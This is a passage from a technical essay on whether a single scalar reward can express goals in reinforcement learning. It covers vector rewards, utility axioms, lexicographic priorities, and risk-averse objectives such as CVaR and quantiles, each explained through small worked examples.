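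It is less clear how much the weighted sum's failure matters. Pareto Q-learning and the weighted sum both missed one trade-off, a treasure worth 6.78 at a cost of 7.46. But a submarine that went for the farthest treasure 85 per cent of the time and the nearest otherwise would bring back about 15.9 on average, at the same average cost. Mixing the two also beats the other missed trade-offs whose values Shah and Jeewa report. The weighted sum is therefore enough for the owner if only averages count, but not if each voyage has to strike a particular balance.

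In their other test environment, Four-Room, an agent collects three kinds of shape, which required 64 weightings, and nobody knows the true front. The ranking reversed there, with the weighted sum finding more solutions than Chebyshev scalarisation (12 against 9 in the paper's table of results, 14 against 11 in its text). By either count, most of the weightings led to a duplicate or to nothing useful. Pareto Q-learning could not run in Four-Room because its table of estimates becomes too large. Shah and Jeewa recommend moving to algorithms that learn many solutions at once, but their evidence for this comes from the smaller environment.

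### When the price of fuel rises

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that vector rewards let an agent adapt. They imagine a self-driving car trained on a scalar reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, somebody must redefine the reward and retrain the car.

Suppose a car's fast route takes 30 minutes and 4 litres of fuel, its slow route takes 40 minutes and 2 litres, and a minute of the owner's time is worth 0.30 euros. At 1 euro a litre, the fast route costs 13 euros and the slow one 14. At 2 euros a litre, they cost 17 and 16, so the car should switch to the slow route. The car can work this out at once if it has recorded minutes and litres separately, but not if it has learned only the totals of 13 and 14, because it can't tell how much of each was fuel.

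With many possible routes, the car would learn a set of policies in advance, each suited to different priorities, an approach called multi-policy learning. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport authority that wants short journeys and low pollution and has to buy pollution credits whose price changes daily. Computing a new plan every day may be infeasible, but the authority can do a larger computation once to find a set of plans, then look up the best one each morning. If the trade-off is a weighted sum, a finite set can contain a best plan for every price.

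Vamplew and colleagues apply the same reasoning to perception. An animal with good eyesight may do best to look carefully before deciding whether to fight or flee. As its sight fades, looking takes longer and reveals less, so fleeing early becomes better. They think an agent that tracks time and accuracy separately will adjust to this more readily than one that combines them in a fixed mixture.

A defender of scalar reward can reply that the price of fuel belongs in the agent's state. A car that has driven under many prices and can see the current one could learn from a single reward to take the slow route when fuel is expensive. The same holds for an animal that can sense how well it sees. But the first car would need experience of different prices, whereas the car with separate records needs only to know how many litres each route uses. Separate records are therefore more efficient, though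 only for objectives that somebody thought to include. If the city began to charge for noise, a car whose vector omitted noise would also have to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn about factors that do not matter yet, but somebody still has to anticipate them.

### Which case is the general one

Silver and colleagues treat problems with several objectives as special cases of a general problem with a scalar reward. Vamplew and colleagues argue that scalar rewards are the special case, because a scalar is a vector with one component. An agent that can handle vector rewards can therefore handle scalar ones. But converting a vector into a scalar loses information, so an agent built for scalars cannot always do what an agent built for vectors can.

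This is correct about the form of the reward, but a vector does not specify what the agent should do. Neither (10,0) nor (0,10) is better until somebody supplies a utility function. The agent then has a single quantity to maximise again, and Silver and colleagues can describe that as their general problem. Their description fits a utility applied to each episode, but fits less well when the utility applies to averages, for the reason the coin toss illustrates.

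Vamplew and colleagues also argue that several of the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list involve conflicting objectives. For example, a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing that person's trust, and they think an agent with several objectives is far more likely to use language in such a sophisticated way. This part of their argument is weaker, because conflicting aims don't each require a separate reward. An agent rewarded only for food would still have reason to keep a useful friend's trust, since a friend who no longer trusts it will bring less food later.

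They acknowledge that an agent with one reward could develop several internal ones, much as evolution produced animals with many drives. But they object that such an agent would have to modify its own internal structure, and that designers would do better to build in the separate rewards. They concede that this is a practical consideration, not an argument against the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is theoretical.

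### Does the vector only postpone the single number?

An agent with a vector reward still has to act. When the mining company chooses a mine, it in effect decides how much zinc is worth giving up for copper. Advocates of vector rewards largely accept this. Roijers and colleagues assume that someone always reduces the vector to one utility before the agent acts, even if only in the user's head. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise assumes a function that maps the several values of a policy to one number, although its details may not be known in advance. Vamplew and colleagues propose that future AI systems compute a set of policies for all possible utility functions and carry out the one that best fits their current function. An overseer would then review the outcome and could change the function.

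Keeping rewards separate in a vector only postpones the trade-off between them, but the timing matters. Roijers and colleagues imagine planners who could make a transport system more efficient with a new railway line that would spoil a beautiful view. A single reward would require them to decide before training how much the view is worth in the abstract. If the rewards are kept separate, they can instead compare actual plans after training, which decision analysts have long found easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs. This is especially useful when the planners are a committee whose members disagree.

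Whether an agent has one reward or several, its policies are eventually compared by a single number. With several rewards, that number can come from a utility function that scores the average returns of finished policies in any way, including ways that no sum of rewards can reproduce.

Roijers and colleagues' premise is also open to question. If the committee picks one of three plans, its choice shows that it preferred that plan to the other two on that day. It does not show that the members have a scale on which they could have valued the view beforehand, or that they would choose consistently if offered a fourth plan.

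## Which goals a single reward can express

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when choices such as the committee's fit a single scale. They considered choices between lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to a set of outcomes. They proved that a person chooses as if maximising the average of one number exactly when the choices meet four conditions. Bowling and colleagues apply this result to reinforcement learning by treating the agent's whole history of observations and actions as the outcome. They add a fifth condition about time and prove that a Markovian reward can express a goal if and only if the goal meets all five.

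### The five conditions

In this theorem, a goal is a preference between lotteries over histories. The conditions, or axioms, are these:

- Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity means that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two the person prefers.
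- Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference means that putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which depends only on that step.

Continuity lets us turn a ranking into numerical values. Suppose the owner of the corridor robot prefers docking to waiting, and waiting to a fall down the stairs. This ranking doesn't show how bad the fall is, but we can find out by asking what chance of docking, with a fall otherwise, would be as good as waiting. If the owner answers "an even chance", rewards of 1 for docking, 0 for waiting and −1 for falling fit. If the owner insists on a 99 per cent chance, the fall must be worth −99, because 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava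 and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) constructs a full set of values in this way. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Every other outcome gets the probability at which the owner would be indifferent between that outcome and a gamble between the best and the worst.

The fifth condition gives a reward its familiar form, in which the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus γ times the value of the rest. If γ is 0.9, putting the same step before two futures weakens a preference between them from strength 10 to 9. If γ is 0, nothing after the step matters, so the run has effectively ended. The theorem lets γ differ from step to step, so it covers more goals than the fixed discount factor most researchers use would allow. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a different fifth condition, memorylessness, which means the past never affects a preference between two futures. Bowling and colleagues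 show that the two conditions are equivalent if γ can also be greater than 1.

The first four conditions are enough for a scalar reward to express a goal if the reward may depend on the past. They imply that every history can be assigned a value, so the designer can reward each step with the change in value it brings, and these rewards add up to the value of the whole history. Silver and colleagues let rewards depend on the entire history, so their claim about scalar reward requires only these four conditions. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing such a reward can require a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent or observer may not have.

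### Goals that need a memory

Abel and colleagues describe a task with two states and two actions that no Markovian reward expresses. The agent must take each action in exactly one state. For example, a courier might have to leave a red leaflet at one of two houses and a blue leaflet at the other.

Suppose a red leaflet earns a at the first house and c at the second, while a blue one earns b and d. Both acceptable plans, red then blue and blue then red, must earn the highest possible total, M, so a + d = b + c = M. The two unacceptable plans earn a + c and b + d, which add up to 2M. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M, and leaving two red leaflets earns as much as following the instructions. Discounting the second reward does not change the argument.

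This goal violates the fifth condition, because a blue leaflet at the second house is correct if the first house got a red one and wrong if it got a blue one. State augmentation solves the problem. If the state records the colour left at the first house, the designer can give a reward of 1 for leaving a different colour at the second.

To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. For each setting, they tested 200 sets with an algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Failures are therefore not limited to contrived examples. But people do not choose goals at random, so the experiment does not show how often real designers would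 encounter them.

Some of the failures come from requiring all acceptable policies to be equally good. Suppose any plan will do except leaving blue leaflets at both houses. No reward could make exactly the three acceptable plans tie for best, but a reward of 1 for each red leaflet gives them totals of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable plan 0. Requiring only that acceptable plans earn more than unacceptable ones does not help the courier who must leave different colours, because the two good plans together always earn as much as the two bad ones.

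Abel and colleagues also describe a task that a reward cannot express, one that requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to their theorem's assumption that two policies are equally good if they always produce the same histories. This assumption excludes goals that depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Skalse and Abate reach a related conclusion about goals that concern what an agent could do.

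### Combining several objectives

Skalse and Abate consider a designer who has several Markovian rewards and ranks policies using only each policy's expected return on each reward. Their first theorem states that a single Markovian reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does.

The proof relies on expected return being linear. Expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking an action in a state multiplied by how often the policy takes it there, with later occasions discounted. If two policies have the same expected return on every original reward, the designer's rule must rank them equally, so the single reward must also give them equal returns. A linear function that stays constant whenever several other linear functions do must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar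 theorem in 1955 about combining the preferences of several people.

Skalse and Abate use the theorem to show that a single reward cannot express four natural rules, except in special cases where the rule loses its point:

- The lexicographic rule ranks policies by their expected return on the first reward, and looks at the second only to break ties, the third only to break the remaining ties, and so on. A single reward is enough if all the rewards that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or in exactly the reverse order, because the first such reward then settles everything.
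- The maximin rule ranks policies by their lowest expected return. A single reward is enough if the same reward gives the lowest return for every policy.
- The threshold-counting rule sets a target for each expected return and counts how many targets a policy meets. A single reward is enough if, for each target, either every policy meets it or none does.
- The satisfy-then-maximise rule first requires the expected return on one reward to reach a threshold. Policies below the threshold rank by that return. Policies that reach it rank above them and are ordered by their return on a second reward. A single reward is enough if no policy can reach the threshold, if every policy does, or if the two rewards rank policies identically.

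Suppose a parent has one theatre ticket and two children, Anna and Ben. One reward measures Anna's benefit and the other measures Ben's. Giving Anna the ticket yields (1, 0), giving it to Ben yields (0, 1), and tossing a fair coin yields (0.5, 0.5) on average. The table shows how each rule ranks the three options.

| Rule | Ranking, best first | Can one reward express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic, Anna before Ben | Anna, coin, Ben | Yes: 1 for Anna, 0 for Ben |
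| Maximin | Coin, then Anna and Ben equally | No |
| Threshold counting, target 0.5 for each child | Coin, then Anna and Ben equally | No |
| Satisfy then maximise: at least 0.5 for Anna, then as much as possible for Ben | Coin, Anna, Ben | No |

A single reward gives the toss the average of what it gives the two definite choices, as with the mining company's coin, so it can't rank the toss above both. Three of the four rules require that ranking. A single reward can express the lexicographic rule here only because one child's gain is always the other's loss, which is one of the exceptions Skalse and Abate allow.

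### When a coin toss is the best choice

The parent who follows the maximin rule violates independence. The parent is indifferent between giving the ticket to Anna and giving it to Ben, so independence implies that tossing a fair coin between them is as good as giving it to Ben outright. But the parent strictly prefers the toss. State augmentation doesn't help if the outcome is only who gets the ticket.

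The satisfy-then-maximise rule violates both independence and continuity, as Bowling and colleagues find for constrained goals in general. The parent who follows it prefers tossing the coin to giving Anna the ticket. Independence fails because this preference reverses if each option is combined with an even chance of giving the ticket to Ben instead. Anna's chance then falls to 0.25 with the coin toss, which is below the threshold, and to 0.5 with the other option, which meets it. Continuity fails because the parent ranks giving Anna the ticket between tossing the coin and giving it to Ben, but no gamble between tossing the coin and giving it to Ben is exactly as good as giving it to Anna. Any chance of giving Ben the ticket without a toss, however small, takes Anna's chance below 0.5 and makes the gamble worse. With no such chance, the gamble is just the coin toss, which is better.

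These goals might be unreasonable. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining that the coin that mixes the lotteries has already been tossed but the result has not been revealed. If it came up heads, the person gets the same thing whichever option they chose. If it came up tails, only their preference between the two original lotteries matters. On this reasoning, a parent whose coin has come up for Anna is about to do what they could have done without the coin, so the toss has gained nothing.

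The parent can answer that a fair procedure matters in itself. A defender of scalar reward would then include the toss in the history and reward the parent for using it. This works for a single ticket, but only because the designer has specified the procedure. This approach also weakens independence as a test of goals, because many apparent violations disappear once outcomes are described in more detail. It works less well for the mining company that wants equal amounts of copper and zinc on average, because an average is not a feature of any single season.

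Psychologists, notably Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have shown that people's choices often depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern model. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is distinct from their behaviour, so irrational behaviour is not evidence of an irrational goal. This is a good reply when people make mistakes, but it doesn't settle the parent's case, since the parent may still prefer the toss after careful thought.

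If independence fails, the designer can keep the rewards separate and optimise the rule directly. Skalse and Abate suggest doing this by gradual improvement, which requires a rule that changes smoothly with the returns. For maximin, they replace the lowest return with a weighted average in which a return J has weight e^(−αJ), so low returns count much more. With α = 5, giving Anna the ticket scores about 0.007 and tossing the coin scores 0.5. Because the average changes smoothly, an agent can approach the toss in small steps. They don't test the method.

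### Goals with strict priorities

A person with strict priorities, such as "safety first, then profit", violates continuity but can satisfy independence. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) starts from a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If a preference meets the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions but not continuity, we can still represent it by giving each option a list of numbers. The person compares options by their first numbers, then by their second numbers if the first are equal, and so on.

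Hausner's theorem does not determine how long the list must be. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a condition, Safety First, under which two numbers are enough. The condition is that one outcome is so bad that any gamble with a chance of it, however small, is worse than every gamble without one. The first number is minus the probability of that disaster, and the second is the expected value of the safe outcomes. For example, a gamble with a one-third chance of disaster, a one-half chance of an outcome worth 6 and a one-sixth chance of an outcome worth 12 scores (−1/3, 5). Any gamble with a smaller chance of disaster is better, even if its safe outcomes are worth nothing.

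They extend this to sequences of events under a version of memorylessness. Suppose an agent collects a reward of 10, its only reward, and then faces a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Its score is (−0.1, 9), because the 10 counts only if the run ends safely. With an ordinary reward, the agent would have received the 10 immediately, and a later disaster could not cancel it.

A single reward can't reproduce strict priorities in the theatre ticket example if the parent can also let the ticket go to waste, which yields (0,0). The two rewards are then no longer exact opposites, so the exception no longer applies. Suppose the parent puts Anna's benefit first. Under the lexicographic rule, any nonzero chance of giving Anna the ticket, even one in a million, is better than certainly giving it to Ben, even if the ticket is otherwise wasted. If a single reward counts Anna's benefit w times as much as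 Ben's, giving Ben the ticket is worth 1 and a gamble that gives it to Anna with probability p is worth pw. Whatever the value of w, pw is below 1 when p is small enough, so the single reward wrongly ranks giving Ben the ticket above that gamble.

However, a single reward can still select the best policy. Any w above 1 makes giving Anna the ticket the best choice, as the lexicographic rule requires. The same approach works in any known environment with finitely many states and actions, since it has finitely many deterministic policies. Let δ be the gap between the highest expected return on the first reward and the next highest, and let D be the largest difference in expected return between any two policies on the second reward. If the first reward is weighted by more than D/δ, no gain on the second can make up for falling short of the highest return on the first. Shakerinava and colleagues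 also remark that a simpler scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed.

This solution has two weaknesses. First, the weight depends on the environment. If the parent can give Anna only a hundredth of the benefit, the weight has to exceed 100 instead of 1. Second, the weighted sum can rank imperfect policies wrongly, which matters because training often ends with one. With a weight of 100, giving Anna the ticket once in 200 times and otherwise wasting it earns 0.5, while always giving it to Ben earns 1, even though the lexicographic rule prefers the first policy. If the first reward measured safety, an agent that had not yet found the best policy could earn more by giving up a little safety for a large gain elsewhere.

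Lexicographic goals keep some convenient properties of ordinary rewards. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, a lexicographic goal has a policy that is best from every starting state and takes one fixed action in each state. In a constrained problem, the best policy may depend on where the agent starts, and it may have to act at random, like the parent who must give Anna at least an even chance. They attribute this difference to the fact that lexicographic goals satisfy independence while constrained problems violate it. Their proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at every level of priority, so the theorem as stated does not cover the Safety First score, which does not discount the chance of disaster.

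Strict priorities can also rule out useful behaviour. Every taxi journey carries some risk of a fatal crash, so a taxi that puts avoiding crashes strictly first would stay in the garage if that were even slightly safer. Most people accept small risks for ordinary benefits, which suggests that their goals satisfy continuity even when they call safety an absolute priority. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only when people refuse any trade-off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. They suggest using these objectives to keep an AI system inside a closed test environment.

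### Missing and circular preferences

A scalar reward either ranks one policy above another or scores them equally, so it can't express a preference that leaves two policies unranked. Bowling and colleagues distinguish such a preference from indifference, such as being equally happy with an apple or a banana. They cite the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 developed a utility theory without completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared. A designer could represent such a goal by keeping several rewards and preferring one policy to another only if it scores higher on all of them.

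Intransitive preferences have no comparable remedy. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of numbers can represent those preferences. Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal contains such a cycle.

### Alternatives to a Markovian reward

Some of these remedies, such as adding a memory or keeping several rewards, amount to new ways of specifying an objective. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 such methods. In this comparison, one method is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can. The comparison covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and policies that depend only on the current state.

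They prove that each of five methods can express a task that the other four can't:

- Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term to the reward that depends on the policy's own probabilities, for example to encourage varied behaviour.
- Nonlinear Markov rewards apply a function to the return, which could favour policies whose average return is close to 5 instead of as high as possible.
- Reward machines switch between reward functions according to a small internal memory, which could record the colour of the courier's first leaflet.
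- Linear temporal logic specifies a condition on the whole run, such as "eventually reach the dock and never enter the stairwell", and ranks policies by their probability of satisfying it.
- Limit average reward ranks policies by their reward per step in the long run.

A few of the 17 methods, including one that lists the desired ordering of all policies, can express everything that the others can. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these general methods is practical to optimise, so they advise practitioners to choose a method to suit the task. They also warn that many techniques for learning a reward from human judgements assume that the goal is Markovian, and so share the limits of Markovian rewards. A single ordering in a single environment is enough for them to conclude that one method cannot express everything another can. Their comparison therefore establishes that the methods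 differ, but not how often the difference would matter to someone training an agent.

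## Risk-averse and quantile goals

Caution about risk is another goal that is hard to express with a Markovian reward. Skalse and Abate describe an agent choosing between a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it, although a cautious person might prefer the 5. Economists usually model such caution with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit adds less than the one before. With the square root as the utility function, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.24, while the gamble has an average utility of 1.66.

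As in the earlier choice between certain food and a coin toss, the square root has to apply to the total, which causes difficulty when rewards arrive over many steps. If an agent collects 1 unit four times, adding the square roots of each unit gives 4, but the square root of the total is 2.

### Why another Markovian reward does not help

Skalse and Abate's second theorem rules out a new reward for each step whose return equals the square root of the original return. The theorem states that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards put all trajectories (endless sequences of states and actions) in the same order, then one return must be an affine transformation of the other, meaning a positive multiple of it plus a constant. Such a transformation does not make the agent more cautious. If all the amounts in the opening example double, the gamble is worth 11 on average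 and the certain option 10, so the agent still gambles.

A new reward cannot always reproduce the square root of the original return. Suppose an agent can do A or B at every step, the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the discount factor is 0.5. Always doing A is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, doing A once and then B forever is worth 1, and always doing B is worth 0. The square roots are 1.41, 1 and 0. To match the first and last of these, the new reward must be 0.71 for A and 0 for B. Doing A once and then B forever is then worth 0.71 instead of 1.

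The proof generalises this. Like the expected return, the return of a single trajectory is linear in the discounted counts of each action in each state. With a discount factor of 0.5 or more, sequences built from two kinds of step, A and B, can produce every split of the discounted count between them. For a reward to express a curved utility function, the curve would therefore have to match a straight line everywhere, which is impossible. Below 0.5, some splits cannot be produced. At 0.4, for example, a sequence that starts with A has a discounted count of at least 1 for A, and one that starts with B has at most 0.67. Skalse and Abate do not know whether the theorem still holds below 0.5, but practitioners almost always use a higher discount factor. The theorem rules out all the standard risk-averse utilities, including exponential, logarithmic and quadratic ones.

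The requirement that the two rewards agree on all trajectories is more important, because most trajectories are impossible in any particular environment. Skalse and Abate describe an exception, a tree-shaped environment in which the agent never returns to an earlier state and earns nothing after reaching the end of a branch. There, the designer can make the new return any function of the old one. They consider this exception unhelpful because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward would produce different behaviour elsewhere. That objection is fair if the designer doesn't know where the agent will operate. But the exception works only because each state in a tree reveals everything that happened on the way to it, which suggests a remedy.

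### Why the past matters

Suppose the agent has already collected 20 when it meets the opening choice. Taking the 5 gives a total of 25, whose square root is 5. The gamble gives a total of 20 or 31, whose square roots average 5.02, so the agent should now gamble. It should do so whenever it has already collected more than about 10.1. The best action for the same choice therefore depends on what the agent has collected, which a policy that sees only the current state can't take into account.

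A penalty on variance has the same effect. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. The second policy is better when the penalty per unit of variance is more than 2, but the agent can follow it only by remembering the first reward. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to their condition about time.

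Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out which goals an agent can optimise without such a memory. They studied tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, where the agent finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step, as most reinforcement learning methods do. They proved that any suitable goal must satisfy independence and a translation property, meaning that adding the same amount to two options never reverses the preference between them. The square root lacks the translation property, because adding 20 reverses the preference for the certain 5. Among goals that vary continuously with the distribution of returns, only the ordinary average and exponential utilities are suitable.

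Under an exponential utility such as 1 − e^(−0.1x), where x is the total, the opening gamble is worth the same as a certain 4.06 or so, whatever the agent has already collected, so the agent always prefers the 5. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate, who rule out exponential utility only for rewards with a fixed discount factor. If a step earns r, the designer can set its reward to 1 − e^(−0.1r) and multiply all later rewards by e^(−0.1r). The rewards then add up to exactly the utility of the total. As long as r is never negative, Bowling and colleagues' framework permits this, because it lets the discount vary from step to step. Theorem 2 is therefore partly a result about fixed discounting.

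Ordinary discounting causes another problem for exponential utility, because it makes the agent's choice depend on timing. With a discount factor of 0.9, later rewards count for less, so the agent is less cautious about them. If the opening choice comes after ten steps, the gamble is worth about 4.98 and the agent takes the 5, but after eleven steps the gamble is worth about 5.03 and the agent takes it instead. Marthe and colleagues note that one can still compute the best policy, but that it changes over time.

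Marthe and colleagues proved that learning the whole distribution of returns, an approach called distributional reinforcement learning, does not extend the set of goals an agent can optimise exactly. It does let the agent estimate how risky a given policy is, which is therefore much easier than finding the least risky policy. They tested these estimates on a chain of 70 steps that each gave a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, using 1,000 points to approximate each distribution. The errors grew with the square of the number of steps, as their theory predicted.

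### Adding the total to the state

State augmentation solves the problem for the square root, as it does for the mining company that needs both minerals every season. The designer adds the total collected so far to the state and gives a reward equal to the square root of that total when the run ends. This reward is Markovian in the larger state. Reaching the choice with 0 collected and reaching it with 20 are now different states, so the best policy can take the 5 in the first and gamble in the second.

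Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the added number the stock. With discounting, the agent updates the stock by adding each new reward and dividing the sum by the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 9 adds 10 to the stock, because a reward of 10 one step later would be worth the same. The agent can then compare, on one scale, what it has with what it may still earn.

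The stock need not start at zero, so one agent can pursue several versions of a goal. Suppose each apple earns 1 and the agent should finish with a stock as close to zero as possible. It will collect three apples if it starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. Ávila Pires and colleagues used this idea to train agents in simple grid worlds and in the Atari game Pong, where a single agent could reach various final scores on request. With an ordinary reward, each target might have required a separate agent.

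### Averages over the worst outcomes

The square root makes the objective cautious by adjusting the value of every outcome. Many engineers and financial regulators instead use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.5, the opening gamble has a CVaR of 0, because its worst half is the 0 outcome, while the certain 5 has a CVaR of 5. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average.

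CVaR has another formula, which makes it possible to optimise. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give it in this form for a return X:

CVaR = the maximum over b of [b − (1/α) × the expected shortfall of X below b]

The shortfall is b − X if the return is below b, and 0 otherwise. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used this formula in 2011 to find the policy with the best CVaR. The method has four steps:

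1. Choose a threshold b.
2. Add the total collected so far to the state, and at the end of the run charge the agent for any shortfall below b.
3. Solve this ordinary problem to find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall, and compute its score from the formula.
4. Repeat for other values of b, and keep the policy with the highest score.

The table applies the method to the opening choice at α = 0.5, where the score is b minus twice the expected shortfall.

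| Threshold b | Shortfall of the certain 5 | Shortfall of the gamble | Better option | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | Certain 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | Certain 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | Certain 5 | 2 |
| 11 | 6 | 5.5 | Gamble | 0 |

The highest score is 5, at b = 5, which is the CVaR of the certain option. The search over b matters because, as the last row shows, an agent trained with a threshold of 11 would choose the gamble, the only option that could reach 11.

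The designer can't try every threshold b, but a grid of values is enough. Lowering the threshold by 0.1 lowers the best score by at most 0.1, so a grid with values 0.1 apart loses at most 0.1. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the approach still works when the policy for each threshold is only approximately optimal. They leave the range of the grid to be decided case by case.

They also consider a designer with the opposite attitude, who wants to maximise the average over the *best* fraction of outcomes. This suits a search for new algorithms, where one exceptional result is very valuable and the designer can discard poor ones. For the opening gamble at α = 0.5, this optimistic version of CVaR is 11.

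### What the repair costs

The larger state requires more computation. If an agent has 1,000 states and its total can be any whole number from 0 to 500, the new problem has 501,000 states. If the total can be any real number, the number of states is infinite, even if the original problem was small. Hau and colleagues report that researchers have considered the approach inefficient in practice for this reason, and Marthe and colleagues say it takes much more computation. The Pong agent shows that the approach is workable in at least one game, where the score can take only a few whole-number values.

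The search over b is a deeper problem for expressing the goal as a scalar reward, because the search is not part of any reward. With b fixed at 5, the penalty for a shortfall is a scalar reward, and every policy that is optimal under it has the best possible CVaR in the opening example. But the right threshold depends on what the environment offers. If the agent could also get 15 for certain, a threshold of 5 would give it no reason to prefer the 15 to the 5, since neither falls short. The designer therefore has to solve the agent's decision problem, at least approximately, before knowing which reward to use.

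No single reward ranks all policies as CVaR does, even if the reward depends on the whole history. Suppose a coin toss first decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or nothing. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the outcomes is now 0 for both options, so CVaR ranks them equally. Any expected return that ranks the certain 5 above the gamble would still do so after the toss is added. CVaR therefore violates the independence axiom. The square-root objective satisfies the axiom, and a reward that depends on the history can express it.

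To avoid the large state, some researchers have the agent track a current risk level between 0 and 1 instead of the total reward so far. This level is the fraction of the remaining outcomes that counts as the worst. A 2015 paper by Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed the method for CVaR, and many others adopted it, including for planning the motion of automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues found that it can give the wrong answer, however finely the designer divides the risk levels.

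Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states and α = 0.5. In one, the agent receives 10. In the other, it can take 0 for certain or a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. If it takes the 0, the worst half of its outcomes averages 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the loss of 50, with overall probability 0.2, and outcomes of 10 for the remaining 0.3, for an average of −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the shortcut gives 4.

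The shortcut fails because it reverses the order of two choices. CVaR works as if an opponent saw the agent's policy and then chose which outcomes make up the worst half. The shortcut instead lets the agent respond to the opponent's choice. If the opponent concentrates on the state with the gamble, the agent gambles and gets the gamble's average of 40. If the opponent leans towards the other state, the agent takes the 0. This secures 4, but a real agent must commit to one policy before the opponent chooses. The shortcut is correct for measuring the CVaR of a fixed policy, which Hau and colleagues suspect is why people missed the mistake. Their criticism does not affect the method that records the total.

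### Plans that change as time passes

The plan that maximises CVaR can also change partway through a run. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent receives 20 and stops, or faces the opening choice between 5 and the gamble. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the outcomes are those in which the agent has to choose, because they are all worse than 20. That half averages 5 if the agent plans to take the 5 and 5.5 if it plans to gamble, so the best plan is to gamble. But if the coin flip leaves the agent with the choice, the CVaR from that point is 5 for the certain amount and 0 for the gamble, so the best plan is to take the 5.

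When an agent maximises expected return, the best plan for the whole run contains the best plan for every later stage, because the expected return now is the average of the expected returns at the next step. Hau and colleagues point out that most risk measures applied to the total return lack this property. Maximising the expected square root of the total return keeps it, provided the agent remembers its total so far.

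Bäuerle and Ott's method makes the agent keep to its original plan. The best threshold in this example is 11, and an agent that keeps this threshold after the toss will still gamble, because its expected shortfall below 11 is 5.5 if it gambles and 6 if it takes the 5. If the designer recomputed the threshold after the toss, the agent would take the 5, and the CVaR of the whole run would fall from 5.5 to 5. Keeping to the plan is right if the designer cares about the run as a whole. But an overseer who considers only the outcomes still possible after the toss will see an agent with a supposedly cautious goal take a gamble that is now worse than the 5 by the same measure.

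A defender of scalar reward could blame this conflict on the goal. Someone who prefers the gamble before the toss and the 5 afterwards violates independence, so Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's defence of that condition applies directly. The argument is stronger here than against the parent who wanted to toss a coin for a theatre ticket, because the designer's inconsistency doesn't make anything fairer. It counts against CVaR as a complete description of what someone wants, but not against caution, which a concave utility can express without the conflict.

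### Quantiles

The quantile of the return at level α, also known as value at risk (VaR), is the largest amount that the return falls below with a probability of at most α. At level 0.4, the quantile of the opening gamble is 0, because the gamble falls below any higher amount at least half the time. At level 0.6, it is 11. The quantile of the certain 5 is always 5, so an agent that maximises the quantile should take the 5 at level 0.4 and gamble at level 0.6.

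At exactly 0.5, the answer depends on how the median is defined. Half of the gamble's outcomes are 0 and half are 11, so any number from 0 to 11 is a median. Hau and colleagues use the highest, 11, which makes the gamble better than the certain 5. An earlier method by Xiaocheng Li and colleagues aimed at the lowest, 0, which makes it worse. Hau and colleagues corrected that method, and the main difference between the two versions is whether the probability of falling short may equal α or must stay below it.

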